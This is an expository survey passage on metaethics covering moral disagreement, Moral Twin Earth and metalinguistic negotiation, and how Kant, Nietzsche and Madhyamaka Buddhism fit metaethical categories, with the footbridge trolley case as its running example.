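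Stevenson, in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), made the same point against Thomas Hobbes, whom he read as defining "good" as "desired by me". On that definition, a person who answers "This is good" with "That isn't so" means "That isn't so, for I don't desire it." The two people don't contradict each other, and would think they did only because of "an elementary confusion in the use of pronouns". Defining "good" as "desired by my community" would create the same problem for people from different communities.

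Ayer accepted a similar result for his own theory. If one man calls thrift a virtue and another calls it a vice, he thought, they are not disputing with each other. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, quote his admission that it was paradoxical to say that people never dispute about questions of value. Ayer's explanation was that what looks like a dispute about values is really a dispute about facts. But that can't explain the footbridge case, in which the two people agree about the facts. (Streumer's reductive realist has a different way out, which is to make a judgment's truth depend on who assesses it.)

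### Disagreement in attitude

Stevenson agreed with Moore that people must be able to disagree sensibly about what is good, but he denied that this requires conflicting beliefs. If one friend wants to go to the cinema tonight, the other wants to go to a concert, and each keeps pressing for his own plan, they disagree in an ordinary sense even if they have no conflicting beliefs about the film or the music. Stevenson called this disagreement in interest, and later disagreement in attitude. It occurs when one person favours something, another is against it, and neither is content to leave the other's attitude as it is.

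C. L. Stevenson held that moral claims are mainly attempts to change attitudes. He said the difference between the traditional theories and his own is like the difference between describing a desert and irrigating it. In one of his examples, a munitions maker declares that war is good. If the man were only reporting his own approval, everyone would believe him and he would have no reason to get excited. If he were reporting that most people approve of war, he would have to give way when a survey showed otherwise. But he might then insist all the more, because there would be more attitudes to change.

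Stevenson also used this distinction to explain when evidence can end a moral argument. Suppose two people are arguing about whether the state should make payments to the unemployed. One opposes the payments only because he thinks they stop people looking for work. This disagreement in attitude rests on a disagreement in belief, so a good study of what people do when they receive the payments could end it. But suppose the two agree about every consequence and still disagree, because one has a sympathetic temperament and the other a cold one. Then no study would settle the argument, and they could only try to influence each other in other ways.

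People who disagree about whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley may disagree about the facts or about moral principles. If two consequentialists disagree only because one thinks the man is too light to stop the trolley, they can settle the question by finding out his weight. A deontologist who thinks pushing him is wrong would not change her mind if she learned his weight.

When Moore read Stevenson's theory late in life, he conceded that it had as good a claim to be true as his own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, he soon returned to non-naturalism and said he couldn't imagine why he had considered abandoning it.

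Stevenson's definition doesn't cover every moral disagreement. A deontologist today disagrees with Bentham, who died in 1832, but she has no hope of changing his attitudes. Plunkett and Sundell therefore treat disagreement as a state that people can be in without ever meeting. But dropping the requirement that people try to influence each other can make the definition too broad. Two passengers who each want the last seat on a train have desires that can't both be satisfied, but we wouldn't normally say that they disagree.

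Gibbard's theory of planning can separate these cases. The passenger plans to take the seat in her own position, and she may think that the other passenger should try to get it too. If so, they have the same plans for each position. But the deontologist plans not to push in the bystander's position, while Bentham plans to push in that same position. This works only if we can agree or disagree with another person's plan, as we can with a belief. A cognitivist will suspect that we can do so only because we already think some plans are correct.

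### Moral Twin Earth

Cornell realists think moral disagreements are conflicts of belief about natural properties, so they seem to have an easy answer to Moore's objection. But they also think "right" refers to whatever property causally regulates people's use of the word, which leads to a new version of the objection.

Hare had described a similar case in 1952. A missionary reaches an island whose people, like him, use the word "good" to commend, but they commend those who collect the most scalps. (Plunkett and Sundell retell the story but reject its stereotypes.) Hare thought the missionary and the islanders plainly disagree about who is good. If "good" meant "does no murder" to him and "collects the most scalps" to them, they would not be disagreeing. He concluded that "good" has the same meaning for all of them because they all use it to commend.

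In papers from 1991 onwards, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons combined this idea with a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam. Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that a different chemical, XYZ, fills the lakes and taps. Its inhabitants call XYZ "water". Most people judge that their word refers to XYZ and ours to H2O, which is what a causal theory of reference implies. Once travellers from Earth had analysed the liquid, they would see that they had no dispute with the locals about what water is.

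Moral Twin Earth, as Väyrynen describes it in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, is an imagined planet just like Earth except for the property that regulates its people's use of "right". Like us, they use "right" and "wrong" to judge actions and institutions, usually act on these judgments, and regard them as especially important in deciding what to do. On Earth, in the story, a consequentialist property such as maximising happiness regulates the use of "right", and Earthlings resent people who bring about less happiness than they could. On Moral Twin Earth, a deontological property regulates it, such as being done on a principle the agent could will as a universal law, and Twin Earthlings resent people who act on principles that fail this test.

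Now suppose that an Earthling and a Twin Earthling are watching the man on the footbridge. The Earthling says that pushing him is right, and the Twin Earthling says that it isn't. Horgan and Timmons argue roughly as follows:

1. If the causal theory is true, "right" refers to whatever property regulates a community's use of it.
2. Different properties regulate its use on the two planets.
3. So if the causal theory is true, the Earthling and the Twin Earthling are talking about different properties, and both may be speaking truly.
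4. But they are talking about the same thing, and they disagree about it.
5. So the causal theory is false.

Comparing chemical samples would end the travellers' argument about water, but learning that different properties regulate "right" on the two planets would not end their moral argument. Horgan and Timmons think the two populations disagree in moral belief and in moral theory, and that this shows moral words don't work the way "water" does.

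If different properties regulated the use of "right" among consequentialists and deontologists in the same city on Earth, the causal theory would imply that they too were talking past each other.

### Doubting the intuition

Some naturalists reject the fourth step. Merli's *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) argues that Horgan and Timmons say too little about the two planets, and that the case loses its force when someone fills in the details. Janice Dowell argues that competence in English makes us good judges of what English words refer to, but not of what words refer to in a language nobody speaks. The psychological evidence is also mixed, since Sarkissian's participants were more willing to say that both parties could be right when one was an alien. Horgan and Timmons's *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth* defends the intuition against at least one attempt to debunk it.

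The causal theory may be wrong even if the intuition is doubtful. Sinhababu (2018), in *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, allows that the original case may not show a moral disagreement. He instead uses cases about a single person's moral judgment to argue that causal theories make false predictions about when such a judgment is true and how anyone could know it.

Väyrynen thinks Boyd's version of the theory escapes the objection anyway, because it requires that using the word "good" help people learn more about what is good. If both communities keep reasoning without bias about what is good, and their uses of the word converge, then the same property has probably been regulating it all along. In that case they have been disagreeing about that property, as Horgan and Timmons want.

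If the two communities' uses of the word never converge, the communities can't be as alike as the story requires. Either the word plays a different role in one of them, or one started with too many false beliefs about goodness or uses unreliable methods. Väyrynen argues that in any of these cases it is no longer clear that the two words refer to the same property.

This is convincing if the role differs, but less so if only the beliefs or methods do. Hare's missionary would say that the islanders are wrong about what is good because they started from false beliefs and reasoned badly, not that they had been talking about something else. The impression that he and the islanders disagree seems to depend mostly on how people use the word "good" in deciding how to live.

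### One role or one privileged property

Other naturalists accept that the two populations disagree and change the theory of reference. One proposal is that "right" refers to the property that fits the word's role in guiding action and settling disputes, which is the same on both planets. Naturalists can develop Jackson and Pettit's theory in this way. Elliott and Isserow argue in *Moral Kombat* that disagreement between communities creates no special problem for analytic naturalism, the broader view that includes Jackson and Pettit's theory.

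This proposal faces a problem if maximising happiness fits the role on Earth exactly as well as passing Kant's test does on Moral Twin Earth. If a theorist says that only one of them really fits, her theory of reference implies an answer to the dispute between consequentialism and deontology, which few people expect a theory of reference to do. If she says that both fit, the words on the two planets refer to different properties again, and the original objection still applies.

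Mark van Roojen and others have instead appealed to privileged properties, which mark real divisions in the world. Being gold is such a property, but being either gold or a Tuesday is not. Perhaps words tend to refer to a privileged property when one is available, even if people apply the words badly. If only one moral property that roughly fits our use of "right" is privileged, people on both planets could be referring to it, and one population would be making many mistakes.

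Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that this would not settle the question that matters. In an example he borrows from Matti Eklund, two communities use "tasty" for different foods, and one community's word picks out a more privileged property because the foods they like all contain a certain chemical element. Nobody would conclude that this community had better taste. If "privileged" is instead a normative word, meaning roughly that people ought to pay attention to the property, then Twin Earthlings can have a matching word, and the same problem arises for "privileged".

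Clarke-Doane argues more broadly that the conflict would remain even if both groups knew everything about both properties. Suppose that we ought to kill one person to save five but ought-twin not to, where "ought-twin" is the Twin Earthlings' word. A visitor who knew both facts would still have to decide whether to kill the one. Clarke-Doane says that, for practical purposes, the two groups might as well disagree about whether they ought to do it.

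A realist can answer that a person who knows what she ought to do, in the fullest sense, has already settled what to do. Clarke-Doane replies that if this settling is another fact, it too will have a counterpart under a different standard, and if it is a commitment, the non-cognitivist was right about what ends deliberation. McPherson and Enoch use a similar argument about "schmeasons" against quietists, and a realist may give the quietist's answer, that the existence of another standard is no reason to take it seriously.

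A naturalist could also accept the third step, reject the fourth and remain a realist. Clarke-Doane's paper comments on a book by Timothy Williamson, who asks why a lack of disagreement should show that the two groups are not both expressing mind-independent truths. It doesn't show this. But anyone who hoped realism would tell her which group to join will be disappointed to learn that both have moral knowledge, each in its own vocabulary.

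Merli suggests being a realist about moral judgments and an expressivist about the last "ought" before action. The Earthling and the Twin Earthling would then be right about different properties and still disagree about what to do. This compromise preserves their conflict, but only by using Stevenson's explanation of it.

### Arguing about a word without saying so

Moore, Hare, Horgan and Timmons assume that people who mean different things by a word can't use it to disagree. Plunkett and Sundell reject this. They begin with an example in which two speakers disagree although neither literally contradicts the other. One says, "There is one proton in the nucleus of a helium atom", and the other answers, "No, there are two." On a common though disputed account of number words, "one" means "at least one", so both sentences are literally true. The speakers disagree because the first has also conveyed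 that there is exactly one.

People can also use a word to convey how they think it should apply. For example, Oscar and Callie are cooking for a party and have both tasted the chilli. Oscar says it's spicy, and Callie says it isn't. They agree about how it tastes, and "spicy" has no fixed threshold, so each can be right by a different standard. But cooks tend to stop adding spice once everyone calls a dish spicy, so it matters which standard they adopt. By calling the chilli spicy, Oscar pushes for a standard that it meets.

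Plunkett and Sundell call this kind of dispute a metalinguistic negotiation. The speakers use a word in different senses, and each argues for the sense they think it should have, usually without discussing the word itself.

Some negotiations over definitions have higher stakes, such as a debate about whether waterboarding prisoners is torture. Suppose one person says it is, following a United Nations definition on which torture is inflicting severe suffering to punish someone or obtain information. The other denies it, following a definition the US Justice Department once used, which required pain as severe as that accompanying death, organ failure or lasting damage to the body. Each may speak truly by their own definition, but they are also arguing about which definition should govern how people treat prisoners.

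Plunkett and Sundell then return to Moral Twin Earth. They suppose that "morally right" means roughly "maximises utility" to Bob, an Earthling, and "accords with the Categorical Imperative", Kant's supreme principle of morality, to Chris, a Twin Earthling. Bob says it is often right to lie to promote human happiness, and Chris says it never is. On this supposition, both speak truly. But even before they met, Bob thought people should use his concept to decide how to treat one another and what to hold each other responsible for, and Chris thought the same about his own. They can't both get their way, so they disagree.

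The same analysis could apply to the footbridge case. Suppose the consequentialist uses "wrong" for acts with a worse outcome than some alternative, and the deontologist uses it for acts that infringe someone's rights. When the deontologist calls the push wrong, she also recommends a concept that covers it. People blame and punish one another for acts they call wrong and teach their children not to do them, so it matters which concept the word expresses.

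Plunkett and Sundell argue that negotiation is always a possible explanation of a moral dispute, though they don't claim that it explains every one. So the fact that two people disagree doesn't show that they mean the same thing. Simple Subjectivists and Cornell realists can both use this defence, which greatly weakens Moore's objection and the argument from Moral Twin Earth. The defence also fits Khoo and Knobe's finding that people sometimes say two speakers disagree but deny that either must be saying something wrong.

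### The objection that nobody is arguing about words

One objection is that the two people on the bridge don't think they are arguing about a word. Plunkett and Sundell reply that ordinary speakers are often mistaken about how language works. They doubt that speakers have any intuitions about a distinction as fine as the one between contradicting someone in a shared vocabulary and promoting a rival concept. On either account, the two people are arguing about what to do.

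They also distinguish what an argument is about from why people have it. Martha and George may argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to decide which car to buy. Similarly, the deontologist may argue about how to use "wrong" because she doesn't want people to use strangers' bodies to stop trolleys.

This reply works better for the chilli than for moral philosophy. A philosopher who has defended deontology for years has usually thought hard about whether she is proposing something or describing it, and many would say that pushing the man was wrong before anyone had a word for it. Suppose the consequentialist let her have the word "wrong", invented a new word for his own concept, and pushed the man anyway. She would not feel that she had won. Plunkett and Sundell can say that she wanted the concept to guide his conduct, and he has given up only the word. But this makes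 the dispute look much more like one about conduct than about words.

Rast, in *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, accepts that some disputes about values are metalinguistic but objects that Plunkett and Sundell get the direction of justification wrong. On their account, speakers argue about the best use of a word on the basis of its existing social role. But many opponents of waterboarding think it should be banned because it is torture, and they would be puzzled to hear that it ought to count as torture because the word helps to get things banned.

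The hardest cases involve the most basic normative words. Two people negotiating over "athlete" or "morally right" are asking which concept they *should* use. If they also mean different things by "should", they have no shared question to negotiate. Plunkett and Sundell acknowledge that words such as "ought" and "good" are the most resistant to their analysis, though they think that even here disagreement alone does not prove that people share a meaning. McPherson and Plunkett (2021), in *Metaethics and the conceptual ethics of normativity*, describe a question that may be this basic. Someone who thinks that prudence recommends an act and morality forbids it may ask what she really and truly should do. If the consequentialist and the deontologist are both asking this question, they share at least one concept, which metaethicists still have to explain.

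### A second-order Twin Earth

Philosophers have extended the idea of metalinguistic negotiation to metaphysics. Amie Thomasson, for example, thinks many questions about what exists have easy answers. If a house is red, then it has the property of being red, so there are properties. She suggests that when philosophers go on arguing about whether properties exist, we can often read them as arguing about which concepts to use. Someone might treat the dispute over moral realism the same way. On this reading, a realist who says there are moral facts and an opponent who denies it are recommending different ways of using words such as "moral fact".

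In *A Second‐Order Moral Twin‐Earth* (*Ratio*), Suarez (2026) uses a new thought experiment against this proposal. The original Twin Earth story concerns people who disagree about what is right, while Suarez's concerns disagreement about realism itself. Suarez argues that the two positions in this case plainly conflict, and that their commitments make it impossible to restate the conflict as a dispute about which words to use.

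Translating a moral dispute into a dispute about which concepts people ought to use might fail when one side is a nihilist about value, who thinks that nothing is good or bad and that nobody ought to do anything. On her view, the translated dispute has no correct answer, and any position she defends in it contradicts her nihilism. A defender of the translation could say that she is only pushing for her preferred vocabulary, without thinking that anyone ought to adopt it. But then she would be more like a friend who wants to go to the cinema than like someone with a theory, and most nihilists think they have a theory.

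Even if Suarez is right, the consequentialist and the deontologist may still be negotiating. Both think that people ought to do some things and not others, so both can accept that there are concepts people ought to use.

### Neighbours and strangers

How much a metaethical category changes the description of a moral dispute depends on who is having the dispute. If two consequentialists disagree about whether the man is heavy enough to stop the trolley, the category makes hardly any difference, because even a Simple Subjectivist can say that the two have conflicting beliefs about this.

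Suppose the consequentialist and the deontologist grew up in the same town and learned the word "wrong" from the same people. A non-naturalist, a Kantian constructivist and a quasi-realist will all say that the two disagree about whether pushing is wrong and can't both be right. So will a Cornell realist, if she thinks one property regulates the word throughout the town. These philosophers differ over how to find out who is mistaken. The Cornell realist would look for the best overall moral theory, with help from the sciences, while the Kantian would ask what a rational agent could consistently will. The metaethical categories therefore affect how the argument should be settled more than what it is about. The exceptions are the simple subjectivist, who has to say that the two people have misunderstood their own argument, and the error theorist, who has to say that both are mistaken.

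The accounts differ most when the two people come from communities that developed separately. A Cornell realist may then have to say that the two are talking about different properties, while a non-naturalist will usually say that one community is wrong. Stevenson would describe them as he described the neighbours, except that they have had less chance to influence each other.

The category does not change the considerations the two people offer each other in any of these cases. She will talk about the man's rights, and he will talk about the five workmen. They will still have incompatible views about what the bystander should do.

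But the description can affect how they should treat each other, if Enoch is right that people whose preferences merely clash should settle the matter impartially. On the footbridge, this might mean tossing a coin to decide whether the man dies. The deontologist would refuse, and a subjectivist who agreed with Enoch would have to say she was being unreasonable.

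## Kant, Nietzsche and Madhyamaka Buddhism in metaethical terms

Many of the philosophers discussed so far could say which metaethical category they accepted. Immanuel Kant, Friedrich Nietzsche and the Buddhist philosophers of the Madhyamaka school did not know these categories. Scholars have classified all three anyway, but disagree about which categories fit.

### Kant and the source of the moral law

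Kant thought that morality has one supreme principle, the moral law, which he stated in several versions. One version requires people to act only on principles they could will as universal laws. Another requires them to treat humanity, in themselves and others, always as an end and never merely as a means. A bystander who pushes the man off the footbridge seems to use him merely as a means. Kant's readers mostly agree about that but disagree about where the man's worth comes from.

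Two passages in Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* point in opposite directions on whether worth or the moral law comes first. Kant supposes that there is "something whose existence in itself had an absolute worth", and says that only this could be the ground of a categorical imperative. He says that rational beings qualify because their nature marks them out as ends in themselves. This suggests that the law requires us to respect people because they have worth. But a few pages later he writes that "nothing has a worth except that which the law determines for it", which seems to make worth depend on the law. He also says that the will can consider itself the author of the law.

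Realist interpreters of Kant, such as Allen Wood, take the worth of persons as the foundation of his ethics. Constructivists reply that realists merely assert that persons have this worth. They add that Kant rejected every theory that finds the source of morality outside the will, though some scholars doubt that he had moral realism in mind when he did so.

John Rawls, who introduced the constructivist reading, thought that for Kant moral requirements are the outcome of a procedure for testing principles. Formosa points out in *Is Kant a Moral Constructivist or a Moral Realist?* that Rawls said the procedure itself is not constructed but "simply laid out", on the basis of a conception of people as free and equal that we find in our moral experience.

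Christine Korsgaard went further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) explains that she calls her view procedural realism, on which moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for answering them. A substantive realist thinks that the procedures are correct because they track moral truths that exist independently. Korsgaard's argument for the value of humanity goes roughly as follows:

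1. When I choose an end, I must regard it as good.
2. It is good because I have rationally chosen it.
3. So I must regard my capacity for rational choice as unconditionally valuable.
4. Other people have the same capacity, so I must value it in them too.

Rae Langton objects that a severely depressed woman may have stopped valuing herself and her ends. If people have worth because they confer it on themselves, she seems to have lost hers, and we seem to have lost our reason to respect her. William Fitzpatrick attacks the second and third steps. Someone can think climbing a mountain is good because it is a fine thing to do, not because they chose it. An egoist could also accept the first three steps and reject the fourth, since other people's choices are not the source of the value of *his* ends.

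Formosa thinks that Kant doesn't need this argument. A principle is rational only if every rational agent could will it. Nobody could will a principle that lets others use her as a thing, for instance by dragging her about like a box, because that bypasses her capacity to act on reasons. So every rational agent has a kind of veto over principles, and having absolute worth consists in having this status. The depressed woman keeps her worth because she doesn't have to do anything to have it.

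Formosa therefore calls Kant a constructivist, though not "all the way down", because neither the content nor the authority of the moral law depends on anyone's actual choices. He also calls Kant a realist in the minimal sense, since Kant thinks some moral judgments are true. Formosa's Kant even comes close to realism in Street's stronger sense, because the law binds people whatever they value. But Formosa denies that Kant is a strong realist, because Kant does not base the law on a value that exists before it.

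Kleingeld and Willaschek (2019), in *Autonomy Without Paradox*, argue that both sides, like most interpreters, wrongly take Kant to hold that we give ourselves the moral law. If an act of ours made the law binding, a second act could presumably abolish it, which Kant would never have accepted. Kleingeld and Willaschek find no passage in which he unequivocally says that we legislate the supreme principle of morality. On their reading, he says only that we should act as if we were legislating particular moral laws, such as the law against lying. They hold that the supreme principle has no deeper ground, whether in a value or in the nature of agency, just as the principle of non-contradiction has none. Bernstein (2023), in *Autonomy and Objective Moral Constructivism*, replies that Rawls had already read Kant in much this way, as neither a realist nor someone who thinks that an act of will creates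 the law.

Metaethical categories helped make the dispute over Kant more precise by leading interpreters to ask whether the worth of persons comes before the moral law. But they also encouraged the assumption that the law must rest on something. Formosa adds that people who use these categories usually suppose that metaethical questions can be separated from normative ones, which Kant would have rejected. Kant's metaethics is hard to classify partly because its classification depends on which version of the moral law one takes as basic and how one relates the versions.

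### Nietzsche's missing moral facts

In *Twilight of the Idols*, Nietzsche wrote that "there are no moral facts whatsoever" and that moral judgment, like religious judgment, "believes in realities which do not exist". Yet he praised courage and honesty, and he wanted to assess the value of moral values themselves. An interpreter has to explain how he could make these evaluations while denying that there are moral facts.

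*Nietzschean Moral Error Theory* by Hassan collects the evidence for reading Nietzsche as an error theorist. Nietzsche compared morality to astrology, whose practitioners sincerely believe that the stars revolve around human fate. He said he denied morality as he denied alchemy, without denying that some alchemists had believed its premises. He also predicted that people would one day think no more of the world's ethical significance than they now think of the idea that the sun is male or female. In each comparison, people hold false beliefs about the world.

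Maudemarie Clark and David Dudrick think that Nietzsche was an error theorist about all values in *Human, All Too Human* (1878) and became a non-cognitivist in *The Gay Science* (1882). In the later book he says that nature has no value in itself and that we gave it the value it has. He also recommends learning from artists, who can make things attractive by changing how people see them. Clark and Dudrick compare this with Hume's remark that taste gilds and stains objects with colours borrowed from sentiment, and they think both philosophers took values to be projections of feeling.

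Hassan replies that the metaphor of colour cannot settle the matter. Suppose that people experience moral properties as independent features of the world, that feelings cause this experience, and that no such independent properties exist. A non-cognitivist can accept all of this, but so can a subjectivist, and so can an error theorist, who adds that moral judgments attribute those properties to things. In the same book, Nietzsche also says that understanding the origin of moral judgments would spoil the word "duty" for us, as "sin" has been spoiled, which is awkward for Clark and Dudrick. *Twilight of the Idols*, where he denies that there are moral facts, came six years later.

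Nadeem Hussain, in *Honest Illusion* (2007), reads Nietzsche as an error theorist about every kind of value, so he has to explain why Nietzsche still praises courage. He thinks that Nietzsche's "free spirits", the exceptional people who create new values, are fictionalists who regard things as valuable in themselves while knowing that they aren't. Critics object that this fits badly with the importance Nietzsche attached to honesty. They also point out that Nietzsche spoke of *making* things valuable, which sounds like more than pretending that they are.

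Hassan instead limits the error to ordinary people's valuing. Nietzsche used "morality" both for any system of values and for the one he associated with Christianity, which prizes compassion, equality and altruism and claims authority over everyone. He said that *Beyond Good and Evil* did not mean "beyond good and bad". Hassan concludes that ordinary people err because they think they are reporting how the world is in itself, and that free spirits can avoid the error because they know they are creating values.

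This explains how Nietzsche could keep evaluating, but not what a free spirit means by calling courage good. If she means only that she admires it, her view resembles Simple Subjectivism. Clark and Dudrick object that people's admiration doesn't make courage good, just as their disapproval doesn't make murder wrong. Hassan suggests a more sophisticated view, based on work by Alex Silk, on which an evaluation is true if it coheres with the evaluator's attitudes after she has examined them from many perspectives. He admits that this view needs more defence than he gives it.

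Several scholars, including Brian Leiter, warn that Nietzsche had no theory of what moral sentences mean, and that no philosopher in Europe debated cognitivism until the twentieth century. Hassan thinks this warning counts more against reading Nietzsche as a non-cognitivist than as an error theorist. People could believe that astrologers were mistaken long before anyone had a theory of meaning. But saying that a moral sentence only appears to express a belief requires a view about language that Nietzsche never stated.

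The label "error theorist" can still mislead a reader who associates it with Mackie. One of Nietzsche's main complaints was that moral judgments presuppose false descriptions of people, such as that they are ultimately responsible for what they do. This complaint resembles the case against witch trials more than the argument from queerness. Leiter does find a version of the argument from disagreement in one of Nietzsche's notebooks, based on the fact that philosophers have failed to agree about the foundations of morality. Hassan is doubtful, because in *The Gay Science* Nietzsche calls it childish to infer from the moral differences between nations that no morality is binding.

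### Madhyamaka and two kinds of truth

Nāgārjuna, who probably lived in the second century CE, founded the Madhyamaka school of Buddhism. He held that everything is empty, meaning that nothing has a nature of its own, independent of causes, parts and the ways people think about it. Buddhists often illustrate this with a chariot. There is no chariot over and above the wheels, axle and other parts, but "The chariot is outside" can still be a conventional truth. Earlier Buddhist philosophers thought that such things were made of basic elements that existed ultimately, but Nāgārjuna denied that even these elements do.

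Nāgārjuna's opponents objected that if everything is empty, there are no good or bad acts and no Buddhist path to follow. He answered that they had misunderstood the distinction between conventional and ultimate truth. He added that a thing with a fixed nature of its own could never change, so suffering could end only if it was empty. Modern interpreters have often described Madhyamaka as a Buddhist version of scepticism, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Madhyamaka Buddhist Philosophy*, though its arguments may also be metaphysical.

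Suppose that a Mādhyamika (a follower of Madhyamaka) says that killing is wrong. On the minimal definition, she is a moral realist if conventional truths count as literally true. If only ultimate truths count, she is an error theorist about morality, but she is also an error theorist about ordinary objects such as chariots.

Sayre-McCord's explanation of "literally" does not remove the difficulty. The Mādhyamika thinks that "Killing is wrong" and "The trolley is moving" are true in the same way, so she seems to pass his test. Many realists would still feel that she has given morality less than they wanted, because the test compares moral claims with claims that everyone takes to be plainly true, and she thinks no claims are true in any deeper way.

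Requiring mind-independence for realism raises a similar problem. If whatever is conventional depends on minds, a Madhyamaka philosopher is an anti-realist about both morality and diamonds. But she can still distinguish facts about a diamond's price from facts about its composition, so the useful question is which kind of fact moral truths resemble.

In the essay collection *Moonpaths*, a group of scholars called the Cowherds ask whether moral principles can bind anyone if people and actions are only conventionally real, or whether relativism or nihilism follows. Bronwyn Finnigan and Koji Tanaka argued in 2011 that Madhyamaka leaves no satisfactory way to justify moral judgments. Tillemans disagrees in *Madhyamaka Buddhist ethics*. He thinks the answer depends on how one understands worldly reality and what counts as knowledge of it, and that both main branches of the school, Svātantrika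 and Prāsaṅgika, can justify moral claims at the conventional level.

Finnigan, in *Madhyamaka Buddhist Meta-ethics*, replies that the Prāsaṅgikas cannot do this satisfactorily. Interpreters often take them to hold that conventional truth is whatever ordinary people accept. If so, a reformer in a society that approves of slavery seems to have nothing to appeal to, as would also be the case if morality were just socially approved habits, as Ruth Benedict held. Svātantrikas give reasoning a larger role in correcting common opinion, but they must explain what makes one opinion better than another without saying that the better one matches how things ultimately are. *Madhyamaka Ethics*, also by Finnigan, explains that these debates depend on rival accounts of conventional truth and of the reasoning that can distinguish it from falsehood.

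*The Dismal Slough*, a chapter of *Moonpaths*, argues that an account of Madhyamaka ethics has to include an account of justified moral claims and conduct. It therefore rejects the suggestion that Buddhists can be compassionate without a theory of justification. Compassion is also empty according to Madhyamaka, so a teacher who recommends it because everything is empty must explain why the same reasoning doesn't undermine the recommendation.

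*Madhyamaka Metaethics* (Dockstader 2023) draws on the Prāsaṅgika tradition to help modern error theorists decide what to do with morality once they think it is false. It offers two options, which are to give up moral assertion or to adopt a form of fictionalism. An error theorist can borrow these ideas without sharing the Buddhist view of everything else. But if a Mādhyamika rejects moral claims only because nothing exists ultimately, her objection is not specific to morality, whereas Mackie accepted that chairs exist and rejected objective values.

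Scholars also disagree about which normative theory Buddhist ethics fits. Finnigan, in *Buddhist metaethics*, lists writers who classify it as virtue ethics, consequentialism, or a mixture of virtue ethics and utilitarianism.

### MacIntyre's complaint about emotivism

The disputes about Kant, Nietzsche and Madhyamaka all assume that metaethical categories describe something common to moral thought at different times and places. Alasdair MacIntyre doubts this in *After Virtue* (1981). He complains that when philosophers treat past writers in isolation from their societies, "Hume is no longer a Scotsman" and Kant is no longer part of the history of Prussia.

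MacIntyre's main example is emotivism, the view of Ayer and Stevenson. He accepts that Hume's moral theory had emotivist elements, but says that emotivism flourished as a theory only in the twentieth century, in response to particular theories. The most important was Moore's, which held that people recognise goodness by intuition. Moore's admirers at Cambridge settled disputes about what was good by consulting their intuitions, and the most confident speaker tended to win. Someone who watched these discussions might well conclude that people use "good" to express preferences and influence others. Stevenson had been Moore's pupil. MacIntyre thinks the emotivists described this kind of talk accurately but mistook it for moral talk in general.

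He also thinks it has spread, and that modern societies have what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* calls a "culture of emotivism". In his view, people inherited moral words from traditions with shared ways of justifying moral claims. They have lost those ways and now use the words to get what they want, although the words still sound like impersonal judgments.

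One can doubt parts of this history. If moral arguments never persuade anyone, as MacIntyre sometimes suggests, it is hard to see why people would keep using moral words to influence one another. His claim is also a weaker objection to later expressivists. Gibbard and Blackburn appeal to the link between moral judgment and motivation, which may exist in any society, rather than to observations of how people at Cambridge talked.

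MacIntyre gives historians a good reason to distinguish what moral sentences mean from what people use them to do. *The Problems with Emotivism* (2000) defends his view that emotivism is false both as a theory of the meaning of moral language and as a theory of its function. A cognitivist can accept that people in some society use moral sentences mainly to express preferences, so MacIntyre has shown, at most, that one category fits some societies better than others. He needs something like the distinction between cognitivism and non-cognitivism to say what modern people have lost.

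### Cruelty and courage

Bernard Williams raised a different problem. Discussions of metaethics usually concern very general concepts, such as "right" and "good", which philosophers call thin. Williams pointed out that much moral talk uses more specific ones. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, he introduced the phrase "thick concept" in 1985 for ethical concepts whose use the facts seem to control, such as treachery, brutality and courage.

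Suppose the deontologist calls the push cruel. She can't use the word for just anything she dislikes. Parking on a double yellow line may be wrong, but it isn't cruel, because cruelty has to do with suffering and indifference to it. Yet calling the push cruel also seems to condemn it. Väyrynen (2016), in *Thick Ethical Concepts*, uses the term "combination question" for the problem of how such words relate evaluation to description.

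The obvious non-cognitivist answer is to split the concept in two. On this view, someone who calls an act cruel says that it has certain features, such as causing suffering through indifference, and expresses disapproval of acts with those features. John McDowell doubted that this split is always possible. An outsider who did not understand why people condemn cruelty might learn past examples and still not know how to classify a new case, since the examples may have nothing in common except what matters to people who use the word. If so, there is no separate description for the attitude to attach to.

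A non-cognitivist can reply that many ordinary words are hard to define, and that people who share an attitude may be responding to a pattern they can't state. She can also point to words such as "chaste", which many people apply correctly without thinking that chastity is good, so the evaluation looks separable from the description. The second reply works less well for "cruel", since it is hard to imagine someone who uses the word sincerely and sees nothing against cruelty.

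Thick concepts also vary between societies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* notes that two societies may understand courage so differently that they have distinct concepts of it, and that some may have no such concept. Williams thought that people who share a thick concept can have knowledge when they apply it, but may lose this knowledge if reflection leads them to abandon the concept. He was much more doubtful about knowledge of what is right. A philosopher could therefore be a cognitivist about "cruel" and a non-cognitivist about "wrong", but the usual classifications assume one answer applies to all moral sentences.

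Attention to thin concepts can also distort comparisons of normative theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts* warns that neglecting thick concepts may produce a simplistic picture of people's moral thought. It also observes that thick words seem to appear in causal explanations, as when we say that people are starving because others are selfish. It is much less natural to say that people are starving because others are *wrong*. Someone who asks only whether Nietzsche thinks any act is wrong will miss most of his evaluations, which concern courage, honesty, weakness and pity.

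But the consequentialist on the footbridge may agree that the push is cruel and still say that the bystander should do it. The two sides then need a word such as "right" or "should" to state their remaining disagreement. Thick words also can't settle which thick concepts people ought to use. Nietzsche wanted his readers to ask this about compassion, and he could not have put the question using only the concepts he was criticising.

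### Using the categories as questions

A defender of the categories can concede much of this and still use them to ask questions about a text. Some of these questions are less anachronistic than others. Whether moral sentences express beliefs or attitudes is a modern question, but the question of whether things are good because someone values them is at least as old as Plato. In the *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it.

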